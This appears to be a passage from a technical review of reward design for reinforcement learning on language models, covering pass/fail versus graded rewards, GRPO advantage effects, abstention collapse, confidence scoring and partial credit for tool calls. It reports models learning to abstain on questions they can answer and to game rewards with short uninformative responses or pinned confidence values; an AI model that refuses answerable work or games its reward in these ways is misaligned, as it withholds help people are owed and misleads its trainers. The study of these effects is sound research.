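He also points out that an ideal learner would not have this problem. With exact expectations and a KL penalty, training would raise every pass rate between 0 and 1. For example, if the odds of a correct answer grew tenfold, a pass rate of 0.01 would rise to about 0.09. The losses must therefore come from training on only a few rollouts and from updates on one problem that affect others.

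The choice of baseline matters too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces the lost signal to subtracting the group's mean reward, and proposes measuring each reward against a fixed reference instead. In a related test, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts, using rewards of +1 and −1 and a method that still updates the model when all rollouts fail. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it.

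So a two-valued reward can still provide useful training on problems where every rollout fails. But the update only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, and cannot favour a nearly correct attempt over a hopeless one. The model could also have solved many of the problems in that group given more attempts. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time.

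Forgetting clearly plays a part, but which problems the model forgets depends on the training data. In the hard-only runs it forgot easy problems, while in ordinary training it lost problems it had solved only occasionally. Both result from shared parameters, so either could also happen with a fine-grained reward. A pass/fail reward may make the loss of occasionally solved problems more likely, because it doesn't reward the model for keeping alternative correct solutions once one of them works.

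Too little training could explain why some problems remain unsolved, and the *ProRL* results support this for unfamiliar tasks. It does not explain the losses in mathematics, where longer training runs by both Nguyen and colleagues and Chen, Zheng and colleagues lowered pass@k. A limit on answer length can also make problems appear hard. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for the same model cut the share of problems classed as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%. The model had run out of space on some of these problems, and a score of 0 does not show whether an answer was unfinished or the reasoning was faulty.

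This evidence suggests that coarse rewards are one cause of models falling behind on hard problems. They matter most when a problem's pass rate is low relative to the number of rollouts, and the harm depends on how other updates change the model in the meantime. Pre-training helps determine which problems start with such low pass rates.

### Has anyone changed only the number of reward levels?

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same problems with two, three or ten reward levels, keep everything else fixed, and report the results by each problem's initial pass rate. No published experiment appears to do exactly this, though several come close.

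*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares a 0/1 reward with one that also gives 0.5 for a repair that runs but does not fully fix the program. After the two runs split from a common starting point, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25% under the 0/1 reward. The extra level seems to have preserved useful information, but these figures are averages over all repairs and do not show whether the hardest ones benefited most.

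A strict pass mark can remove much of the training signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers received a reward above 0 under pass/fail scoring. Answers that scored as high as 0.92 on the underlying rubric still received 0. With two finer rewards, 62.2% of answers received more than 0. These figures describe the training signal, so they are only indirect evidence about performance on hard questions.

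*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results by difficulty. Its method assigns credit separately to the tokens within an answer, which makes the feedback finer without adding levels to the final score. The researchers sorted problems by GRPO's accuracy on 16 attempts and measured performance on another 16, so that lucky or unlucky attempts would not distort the comparison. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on problems that GRPO never solved in the first set and barely changed on those it solved more than 75% of the time.

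That pattern would be expected if coarse feedback hurt performance on hard problems, but differences in answer length could also explain it. One of the models averaged 1,208 tokens per answer when trained with GRPO and 3,275 with the new method. The new method's two largest gains were over GRPO runs that produced unusually short answers. The finer-grained credit may have helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping too soon.

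## What happens when "I don't know" gets a score of its own?

If a reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer to a factual question, a model never does worse by guessing. Under a 0/1 reward, a guess that is right with probability $q$ earns $q$ on average and an abstention earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading, in both training and benchmarks, helps explain why models keep making confident false statements. The paper recommends taking points off for errors, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model the penalty for an error.

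That advice is sound for an agent that works out the best response to each question separately. But policy gradient training changes parameters that all questions share, and with a penalty for errors it can produce a model that declines questions it would almost always get right.

### Guessing under two scores

With only two scores, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. If a group of rollouts also contains a correct answer, GRPO gives the abstention and the wrong answers the same negative advantage, which makes abstaining less likely. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every advantage is zero. An abstention therefore never gets a higher advantage than a wrong answer in the same group. In *KARL*'s experiments, a 0/1 reward eliminated abstentions early in training, while accuracy kept rising.

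Training with a two-valued reward increases the number of wrong answers only if the lost abstentions outnumber the newly correct answers. Wei and colleagues trained two models this way and tested each on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Averaged over the question sets, the share of wrong answers rose in three of the four combinations of model and document access. For Llama-3.1-8B without documents, abstentions fell from 14.8% to zero and correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, so wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. With documents, the same model also almost stopped abstaining, but its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 52.2%, so its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7%.

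A model that has stopped abstaining may not start again. One experiment in *KARL* used a 0/1 reward for the first stage of training, then switched to a reward that favours abstaining on questions the model can't answer. The abstention rate stayed at zero, because no rollout contained an abstention for the new reward to reinforce.

### What a penalty for errors changes

A third score separates abstaining from being wrong. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. Answering then earns, on average,

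$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. With $\lambda = 1$, answering is the better choice if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. With $\lambda = 4.5$ the threshold is 0.82, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 0.9. A question with $q = 0.7$ is worth answering at $\lambda = 1$, where the average score is 0.4, but not at $\lambda = 4.5$, where it is $-0.65$.

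The +1, 0, −1 scheme that Wei and colleagues use corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. For Llama with documents, it cut the average share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and correct ones from 32.1% to 31.0%. The two-valued reward gave more correct answers in both settings, as expected, since some guesses are right. The two rewards differed most clearly on a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% of these and got 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

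Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If abstaining earns $s$ and a wrong answer −1, answering has the higher expected score when $2q - 1 > s$, so the threshold is $(1+s)/2$. Scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The models trained with these scores abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, an increase in the direction the formula predicts. They conclude that 0 is the best score, but this depends on their default weight of 0 for abstentions. With a weight of 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 would come out ahead, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

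Another option is to keep two scores and give "I don't know" the higher one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), which gives a response 0 if it contradicts documents retrieved from the web and 1 otherwise. Abstaining therefore always earns 1. With this reward alone, a model could decline every question, but the KL penalty keeps it answering.

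With a small penalty, the outputs that earn 1 keep their relative frequencies at the optimum, while wrong answers almost disappear. A model that starts at 60% correct, 38% wrong and 2% abstaining on one question ends up answering it correctly about 97% of the time. If it starts at 0.1% correct, 97.9% wrong and 2% abstaining on another question, it ends up abstaining about 95% of the time. Whether the same reward leads the model to answer or abstain therefore depends on how often it was already correct.

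After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. On the questions it still attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to answer everything, it scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that when the KL penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative responses.

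### Collapse into abstention

A fixed three-way reward can also lead a model to abstain on every question. This happened quickly in *KARL* when Llama-3.1-8B trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64. Once the model always abstains, every group has identical rewards and the model stops learning. Accuracy also dropped early in training at batch sizes of 128 and 256, though less severely.

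*KARL* attributes the problem to early groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO amplifies the effect of these groups by dividing by the standard deviation. If one rollout abstains and seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven failures. This advantage is the same for any positive $\lambda$, so a milder penalty would not weaken the push toward abstaining.

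*KARL* proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the other rollouts in the group. An abstention gets +1 if none of them is correct and −1 otherwise. The first stage of training uses a plain 0/1 reward on half of the data, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The table compares results on Natural Questions, in percentages. The last column is correct answers minus wrong answers, which equals the average score at $\lambda = 1$.

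| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, two scores | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | +12.6 |
| Llama, three fixed scores | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | +23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL* | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | +26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, two scores | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
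| Qwen, three fixed scores | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | +6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | +2.1 |

Losing correct answers is not always a mistake under this rule, although *KARL* treats the lost accuracy under fixed scores as a failure. The Qwen model gave up about half of its correct answers and nearly nine tenths of its wrong ones, which is a good trade when both count equally. By that measure, it even beat *KARL*'s own method. Total abstention is a failure, however, because it scores 0 when Llama could reach +23.4 under the same reward.

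### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

When a model has stopped answering, the KL penalty should pull it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this pull disappears when it is most needed.

Let the model answer a question with probability $a = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is a number that training adjusts. The expected reward is $a\,m(q)$. Because the slope of $\sigma$ is $a(1-a)$, the reward changes with $v$ at the rate

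$$a(1-a)\,m(q).$$

Suppose $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. The KL penalty on the choice between answering and abstaining has the derivative $a(1-a)(v-v_0)$. With $\beta$ as the penalty's coefficient, the total force on $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\,\big[m(q) - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the penalty, so both gradients vanish as the model stops answering and $a$ goes to zero.

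For example, suppose a model initially answers 90% of the time and $\beta = 0.01$. When its answer probability has fallen to 0.5, the penalty pulls it back with a force of about 0.0055. At 0.0001, the pull is about 0.000011, roughly 480 times weaker, although the policy is much further from where it started.

The penalty for always abstaining is also small. KL divergence in this direction averages over the current policy's outputs, and for this model, abstaining on every question has a divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Multiplied by $\beta$, that is a penalty of 0.023 points of reward per question. If the starting model loses more than that on average, always abstaining scores better on the training objective than leaving the model unchanged.

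An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying varied, fades in the same way. The KL penalty used in standard training fades too, but a version with the two policies swapped would not, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. Che and colleagues show that the swapped penalty would keep the answer rate, the share of questions that the model answers, above a floor proportional to $\beta$.

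### How losing questions silence profitable ones

When a model usually gets a question right, $m(q)$ is positive, so the reward pushes it towards answering, even if only weakly. The weakening of that push therefore doesn't explain why a model would decline such a question.

If every question had its own $v$, this would be enough. Each $v$ would settle at $v_0 + m(q)/\beta$, where the bracket in the formula is zero. Suppose $\lambda = 4.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. For a question with $q = 0.95$, $m = 0.725$, so $v$ would settle 72.5 above its starting value and the model would be practically certain to answer. For a question with $q = 0.25$, $m = -3.125$, so $v$ would settle 312.5 below its starting value and the model would be practically certain to abstain. Che and colleagues prove that such a policy follows Chow's rule, except on questions very close to the threshold.

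In a language model, questions share parameters. Che and colleagues represent this with a simple formula in which $v$ is a constant common to all questions plus a multiple of a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of the training questions have $q = 0.25$ and 20% have $q = 0.95$. Answering all of them earns, on average,

$$0.8 \times (-3.125) + 0.2 \times 0.725 \approx -2.36.$$

The losing questions push the common constant down much harder than the profitable ones push it up, so the model becomes less likely to answer either kind. It could learn to tell them apart using the confidence signal, but the constant falls quickly, and once the model gives few answers, there is little gradient to learn from.

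The collapse needs three conditions, and in this simplified model removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average $q$ is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
- The decision to answer depends on shared parameters and a bounded confidence signal.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

Answering the question with $q = 0.95$ earns 0.725 on average and declining earns 0, so the reward correctly favours answering. The model still stops answering it, because an update that correctly discourages answers to other questions also discourages answering this one.

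Grading answers more finely would not solve this by itself. The reward for answering enters the formula only as an average, so a more detailed grading scheme with the same average would have the same effect on $v$. The coarseness that matters is in the reward for abstaining, which is 0 whether or not the model knew the answer.

The collapse is easy to miss during training. Answering every question loses points overall and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the average reward rises as the model abstains more often. Che and colleagues prove that under plain policy gradient the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A developer who watches only the reward sees it improve and then level off just below zero.

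A model that has nearly stopped answering may recover. The confidence signal can slowly gain weight until most of the few remaining answers are to questions where answering scores better on average than "I don't know", and the model then starts to answer more often. If the signal is bounded, this is very slow, because the time needed grows exponentially with the weight the signal must gain.

### Tests on language models

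Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions and $\lambda = 4.5$. They restricted the first token of each output to either an answer symbol or a refusal symbol, and a refusal ended the output. This let them read the model's exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. In the training set, estimated accuracy was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the rest.

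They then measured the effect on 500 separate questions that the model answered with high accuracy. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

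A paired run traced the collapse to the reward advantages of the low-accuracy questions. Che and colleagues set these advantages to zero and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions. With this change, the median probability of answering the 500 good questions stayed at 1.000 in all three pairs. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of test prompts was zero in the collapsed models, compared with a size of 108 in the paired run. In the collapsed models, the gradient of the KL penalty on the answer-or-refuse choice was also below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

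The larger model behaved differently when given the option to abstain. It initially answered only about half of the questions it could solve. Its median answer probability also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, but it recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median had returned to 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still mostly declined to answer a substantial minority of the questions it could solve. This was a single run, so it doesn't show whether larger models recover reliably.

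These experiments are good evidence that questions on which answering loses points can make a model abstain even on questions where answering would gain points, but Che and colleagues chose the question mix so that answering everything would lose points. Both models come from the same family, and the single refusal symbol makes abstaining unusually easy to learn. A model that expresses uncertainty in its own words might behave differently.

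*KARL* provides some evidence that ordinary refusals learned on one type of question can spread to another. After the Qwen model was trained on Natural Questions with three fixed scores, its abstentions rose from 5.8% to 15.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that were not part of its training. Correct answers fell by 6.0 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.8, which is a net loss if the two are weighted equally. Llama's abstentions rose more, from 2.1% to 28.1%, but its wrong answers fell by more than its correct ones, so its score improved.

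### How GRPO cancels the penalty

The full-model experiments used RLOO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation played no part in them. That division causes a separate problem when a model rarely answers. Take a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with rewards of 0 and $-\lambda$. The mean is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$, so the wrong answer's advantage is

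$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65.$$

The $\lambda$ cancels, so a developer who raises the penalty from 1 to 9 gets the same update from this group. If the lone answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

When answers are so rare that a group almost never contains two, the average advantage of answering is

$$q\sqrt{7} - (1-q)\sqrt{7} = (2q-1)\sqrt{7},$$

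which is positive whenever $q$ is above 0.5. The model therefore learns as if $\lambda$ were 1. At $\lambda = 4.5$, a question with $q = 0.7$ loses 0.65 points on average when answered, yet these updates make answering it more likely.

This reverses once answers are common enough that several appear in the same group, because the sizes of the rewards then matter again. Che and colleagues calculate that when $q$ is between 0.5 and the intended threshold, the two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of $1/G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group. How often the model answers these questions therefore depends on the group size, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

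They tested the effect by training only a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a fixed language model. At low answer rates, changing $\lambda$ did not affect the update, as predicted. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

GRPO can therefore both give too little weight to errors and let the model collapse into always abstaining. If most questions have $q$ below 0.5, even the altered rule favours abstaining on them, and shared parameters can still make the model abstain more on the rest. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones does not help much either, because Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected push from the reward unchanged for a given number of rollouts.

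### Why did other training runs succeed?

Wei and colleagues reduced wrong answers with three scores and did not see a collapse. Che and colleagues offer several reasons. With $\lambda = 1$, the altered threshold equals the intended one, so the cancelled penalty makes no difference. The training questions may also have been easy enough, with retrieved documents, that answering every one earned a positive average score. On the main test set, Llama with documents got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong before training, so its average score was already slightly positive.

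This doesn't explain every result. Before training, Qwen without documents got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on the same test set. Training with two scores nearly eliminated abstentions but raised accuracy only to 35.3%, so answering everything would very probably have lost points. After training with three scores, the model abstained on about two thirds of the questions but still answered 24.9% correctly. It did not collapse, even though the first condition for collapse held if the training questions were similar to the test questions.

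Che and colleagues also suggest that a rising reward in a successful run may be a sign of the collapse, but that can't explain these models, which kept giving many correct answers. Their decision to answer more likely relied on better information than the bounded signal in the theory. In the simulations, a model with an unbounded signal did recover.

The total collapse in *KARL* also happened at $\lambda = 1$, so a low penalty does not prevent collapse. Before training, that model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, which fits the condition that answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining. But the outcome also depended on the batch size, which the theory of average updates does not explain. Meeting the condition therefore seems to make collapse possible but not certain.

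The condition may be common on hard factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, scores answers by +1, −1 and 0. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Newer models may do better, but developers can easily recreate the condition by training on questions chosen for their difficulty.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, the probability that its answer is correct. Developers apply the threshold only at deployment, where the system shows the answer if $c$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and abstains otherwise. They can change $\lambda$ without retraining the model.

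The confidence needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to the true probability. Che and colleagues use the Brier score,

$$1 - (Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns only 0.43 and reporting 0 earns 0.70. The expected score changes with $c$ at the rate $2(q-c)$, so the push continues until the report matches the true probability. Every rollout includes an answer, so the signal does not disappear when confidence is low.

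A proper scoring rule alone would create a different problem, because the model could score higher by getting worse at a hard question and reporting lower confidence. If it answers correctly with probability $q$ and reports $q$ as its confidence, its expected Brier score is $1 - q(1-q)$, which is 0.79 at $q = 0.3$ and 0.91 at $q = 0.1$. Adding a reward of $\alpha$ for a correct answer fixes this if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, because the expected total then always rises with $q$. With $\alpha = 2$, the total is 1.39 at $q = 0.3$ and 1.11 at $q = 0.1$.

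In language model tests with $\alpha = 2$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer rate under the deployment threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 on the questions it could answer well, and its accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an answer rate of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.94. Che and colleagues used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test confidence stated in words.

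*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a numerical confidence with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. This greatly improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, without reducing accuracy. Calibration also improved on types of question that were not in the training set. Training with a correctness reward alone made calibration worse.

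Their reward weights correctness and confidence equally ($\alpha = 1$). They prove that its optimum is both accurate and calibrated, but the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. If the model states a confidence of 0 but is right, it earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as for a wrong answer at that confidence. A rare success would then provide no signal, and training could neglect a question because the model had correctly learned that it usually gets it wrong. With $\alpha = 2$, the same success would earn one point more than a failure.

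A simulation by Che and colleagues suggests that the scoring rule has to remain sensitive at low confidence. They made the Brier score constant for every report below the deployment threshold of 0.75. The model's confidence then fell to 0.7499 and stayed there, even on questions where the true probability was much lower. The altered score still never rewarded a dishonest report more than an honest one, but it rewarded them equally when both were below the threshold.

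## Are finer scores better than coarse ones?

Pass/fail scoring gives an answer with one slip the same score as an answer with nothing right. A finer score separates the two, so an update can favour the better attempt even when every rollout fails. This is the main argument for partial credit, and experiments on tool use support it. But partial credit can also keep a model producing half-right answers, and reward models often give different fine-grained scores to equally good answers.

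### Partial credit for tool calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained language models to call tools, meaning outside programs such as a search engine. A call names a tool and gives a value for each of its parameters. The reward awards points for each part that matches a reference call, then converts the total $R$ into a score between −3 and 3:

$$6\,\frac{R}{S} - 3,$$

where $S$ is the highest possible total. Correct formatting earns one extra point.

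Suppose a user wants a train to Lyon on Friday, and the reference call uses one tool with two parameters, the destination and the day. A call can earn up to 4 points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. The table compares this reward with an all-or-nothing version that covers the same range.

| Output | Points | Fine score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
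| Everything right | 4 | +3 | +3 |
| One wrong value | 3 | +1.5 | −3 |
| Right tool, wrong parameters | 1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Wrong tool and parameters | 0 | −3 | −3 |

If no rollout in a group gets everything right, only the fine reward can rank the attempts.

Qian and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. The finest gives credit for partly overlapping names. The next requires the names to match exactly but still gives credit for each correct value. A coarser version requires all of a call's parameters and values to match, and the coarsest requires the whole output to match. The table shows overall percentage accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

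| Model | Partial overlap counts | Names must match | Parameters and values must match | Everything must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2 | 40.7 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 36.0 |

The finest reward did best with all three models, although its lead with Qwen2.5-3B was only 1.6 points. That lead could be chance, because each combination has only one figure and no measure of the spread between runs.

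The two larger drops have different causes. Llama's accuracy on a basic test of writing correct calls fell from 74.4% with the finest reward to 52.0% with the coarsest, as the argument for partial credit predicts. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the same test barely changed (78.0% and 76.4%), but its accuracy at recognising that none of the available tools fits a request fell from 56.4% to 12.2%.

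That ability was fragile. When Qian and colleagues kept the finest reward but shrank its range to between −1 and 1, which made correctness count for less relative to formatting, the score for that ability fell to 16.4% and overall accuracy fell to 39.5%. The Llama result is therefore the clearer evidence that separating near misses from complete failures helps.

### How a mediocre answer can hold back training

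Partial credit can also slow training down, as Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy. Each output $y$ has a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its features, and the parameters $\theta$ turn these into the score that goes into the softmax, called a logit, $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$. If $V$ is the policy's average reward and $A(y) = r(y) - V$ is the advantage, training changes the logit of $y$ at the rate

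$$\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The first term is the output's effect on itself, which is proportional to the output's current probability. The sum adds the effects of all other outputs, which depend on how much their features overlap with those of $y$. If no features overlap and every feature vector has length 1, only $\pi(y)A(y)$ remains. A common output with a modest advantage can then gain faster than a rare output with a large advantage.

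Shang and colleagues illustrate this with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for bad ones. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.01 for the best output, 0.30 for the mediocre one and 0.01 for each of 69 bad ones. The table shows how fast the logits change at the start with these rewards, and when the mediocre output's reward is lowered to −1.

| Output | Starting probability | Rate with 0.8 for mediocre | Rate with −1 for mediocre |
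|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | +0.0144 | +0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | +0.3720 | −0.0060 |
| Each bad one | 0.01 | −0.0056 | −0.0002 |

With the accurate rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. In a softmax, an output becomes more probable only if its logit grows faster than the average over the policy's outputs, which is 0.108 here. The best output therefore becomes less probable at first. As the policy settles on the mediocre output, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best output's advantage shrinks toward 0.2. By then the best output is also less probable than at the start, so the policy is slow to shift to it.

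When the mediocre output also scores −1, only the best output gains. The reward now has just two values and is off by 1.8 points for the mediocre output, yet it leads to the best output sooner.

According to the theorem, this delay can be arbitrarily long. For any length of time $T$, if the best output starts out rare enough, training on the accurate reward takes at least $T$ longer to get close to the top score than training with the mediocre output marked down. This holds when features do not overlap, the mediocre output scores above the policy's initial average, and every other output except the best scores below it.

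If the best output starts with probability $\pi_0$, the proof shows that escaping the mediocre output takes at least on the order of $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, while training without the distraction takes at most on the order of $\pi_0^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as the best output gets rarer. Making the best output a million times rarer raises that ratio by a factor of only about 2.9. These are bounds, so the real ratio may be much larger.

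The proof uses exact gradients, so even an output with a one-in-a-million probability affects every step. Real training uses only sampled outputs, so the theorem leaves out the main weakness of pass/fail scoring. Shang and colleagues partly address this with simulations that use sampled gradients, and they report similar trends.

Overlapping features can change the result. If the best and mediocre outputs share features, updates towards the mediocre one also raise the best one's logit, so the attraction to the mediocre output need not delay learning the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output. Shared features may explain why partial credit worked for tool calls, since a call with one wrong value is almost identical to the correct call.

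### An easy constraint and a hard one

Shang and colleagues then tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They took ordinary prompts and added two constraints that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same pair of constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint a response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

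With one pair of constraints, the model initially satisfied one noticeably more often than the other. Under partial credit, it learned only the easier one, while under the pass/fail reward it learned both. With another pair, the model initially satisfied the two about equally often, and both rewards worked well.

The way GRPO computes advantages suggests a reason. Suppose four of eight rollouts satisfy only the easy constraint and the other four satisfy neither. Partial credit gives the partly correct responses an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, so the policy moves towards responses that ignore the hard constraint. Under pass/fail scoring, all eight score 0, so the policy doesn't change. This helps because its responses stay varied until one satisfies both constraints.

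This works only if the model produces a fully correct response soon enough. If a response satisfies the easy constraint with probability 0.6 and the hard one with probability 0.05, independently, it satisfies both with probability 0.03. About 22% of groups of 8 then contain at least one fully correct response, which is enough to learn from. If the probability of satisfying the hard constraint were 0.001, about 0.5% of groups would contain one.

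A simple calculation also shows how strongly each reward trains each constraint. Suppose that training could adjust the probability of satisfying each constraint separately, through its own logit. Under partial credit, the average reward is $0.5p_1 + 0.5p_2$, and its slope with respect to each constraint's logit is $0.5p(1-p)$. With the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, the slope is 0.12 for the easy constraint and 0.024 for the hard one. Under pass/fail, the average reward is $p_1p_2$, and the slopes are 0.012 and 0.029. The easy constraint's slope is therefore about five times the hard one's under partial credit, but less than half of it under pass/fail.

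But the push on the hard constraint is about the same under both rewards, so in this simple model partial credit would eventually teach it too. Training stalls only if learning the easy constraint also makes the model less likely to satisfy the hard one, for example because the policy settles on a few kinds of response that satisfy only the easy one. Whether that happens depends on the pair of constraints. Shang and colleagues add that partial credit can teach both constraints quickly even when one is much easier at the start, including in cases where pass/fail training fails. So the starting probabilities are a warning sign, but they aren't enough on their own to choose between the two rewards.

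### Reinforcing the best failure

Graded scores also change which rollouts GRPO reinforces. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards that score every failed answer below zero but score some failures lower than others. Suppose four rollouts on a hard problem score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the rollout that scored −1 gets a positive advantage (+1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation), and the update makes that answer more likely even though it is wrong.

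With rewards of 0 and 1, a failure never gets a positive advantage because the group's mean is never below 0, and a pass never gets a negative one because the mean is never above 1. Adding a reward of 0.5 for half-right answers removes this guarantee, since a half-right answer gets a positive advantage when the group's mean is below 0.5 and a negative one when it is above.

Chance also affects training more when scores are finer. A group of 4 to 16 rollouts gives only a rough estimate of the policy's true average reward, and Garg and colleagues point out that the estimate is too low about half the time. When it is, an answer's graded score can fall between the estimate and the true average, so training reinforces an answer that is worse than the policy's average.

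Garg and colleagues argue that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage, and they enforce this by keeping the baseline at or above a fixed correctness threshold. But partial credit is supposed to help by reinforcing the best failure. In Qian and colleagues' scheme, a call with one wrong value gets a positive advantage when the rest of the group did worse, which moves the model towards calls that need only one more correction.

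The disagreement is partly about what produces the scores. Garg and colleagues are mainly concerned with poorly calibrated scores, such as those from a language model that grades answers to problems with an objective solution. Such a model may score one wrong proof higher than another because it is better written. A program that counts matching parameters measures progress towards the correct call, so its ranking of failures is easier to trust.

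### Equal answers with unequal scores

Reward models give the finest scores, since almost any two answers get different numbers. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that many of these differences are spurious. They assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of classes of equal worth, and they treat a difference in score of $\epsilon$ or less as a tie. They then define two measures:

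- Discriminative ability is the probability that, of two answers with different worth, the better one scores higher by more than $\epsilon$.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other.

Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, gets −18.8. With $\epsilon = 3$, the model has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of only 25% over six correct and two wrong answers.

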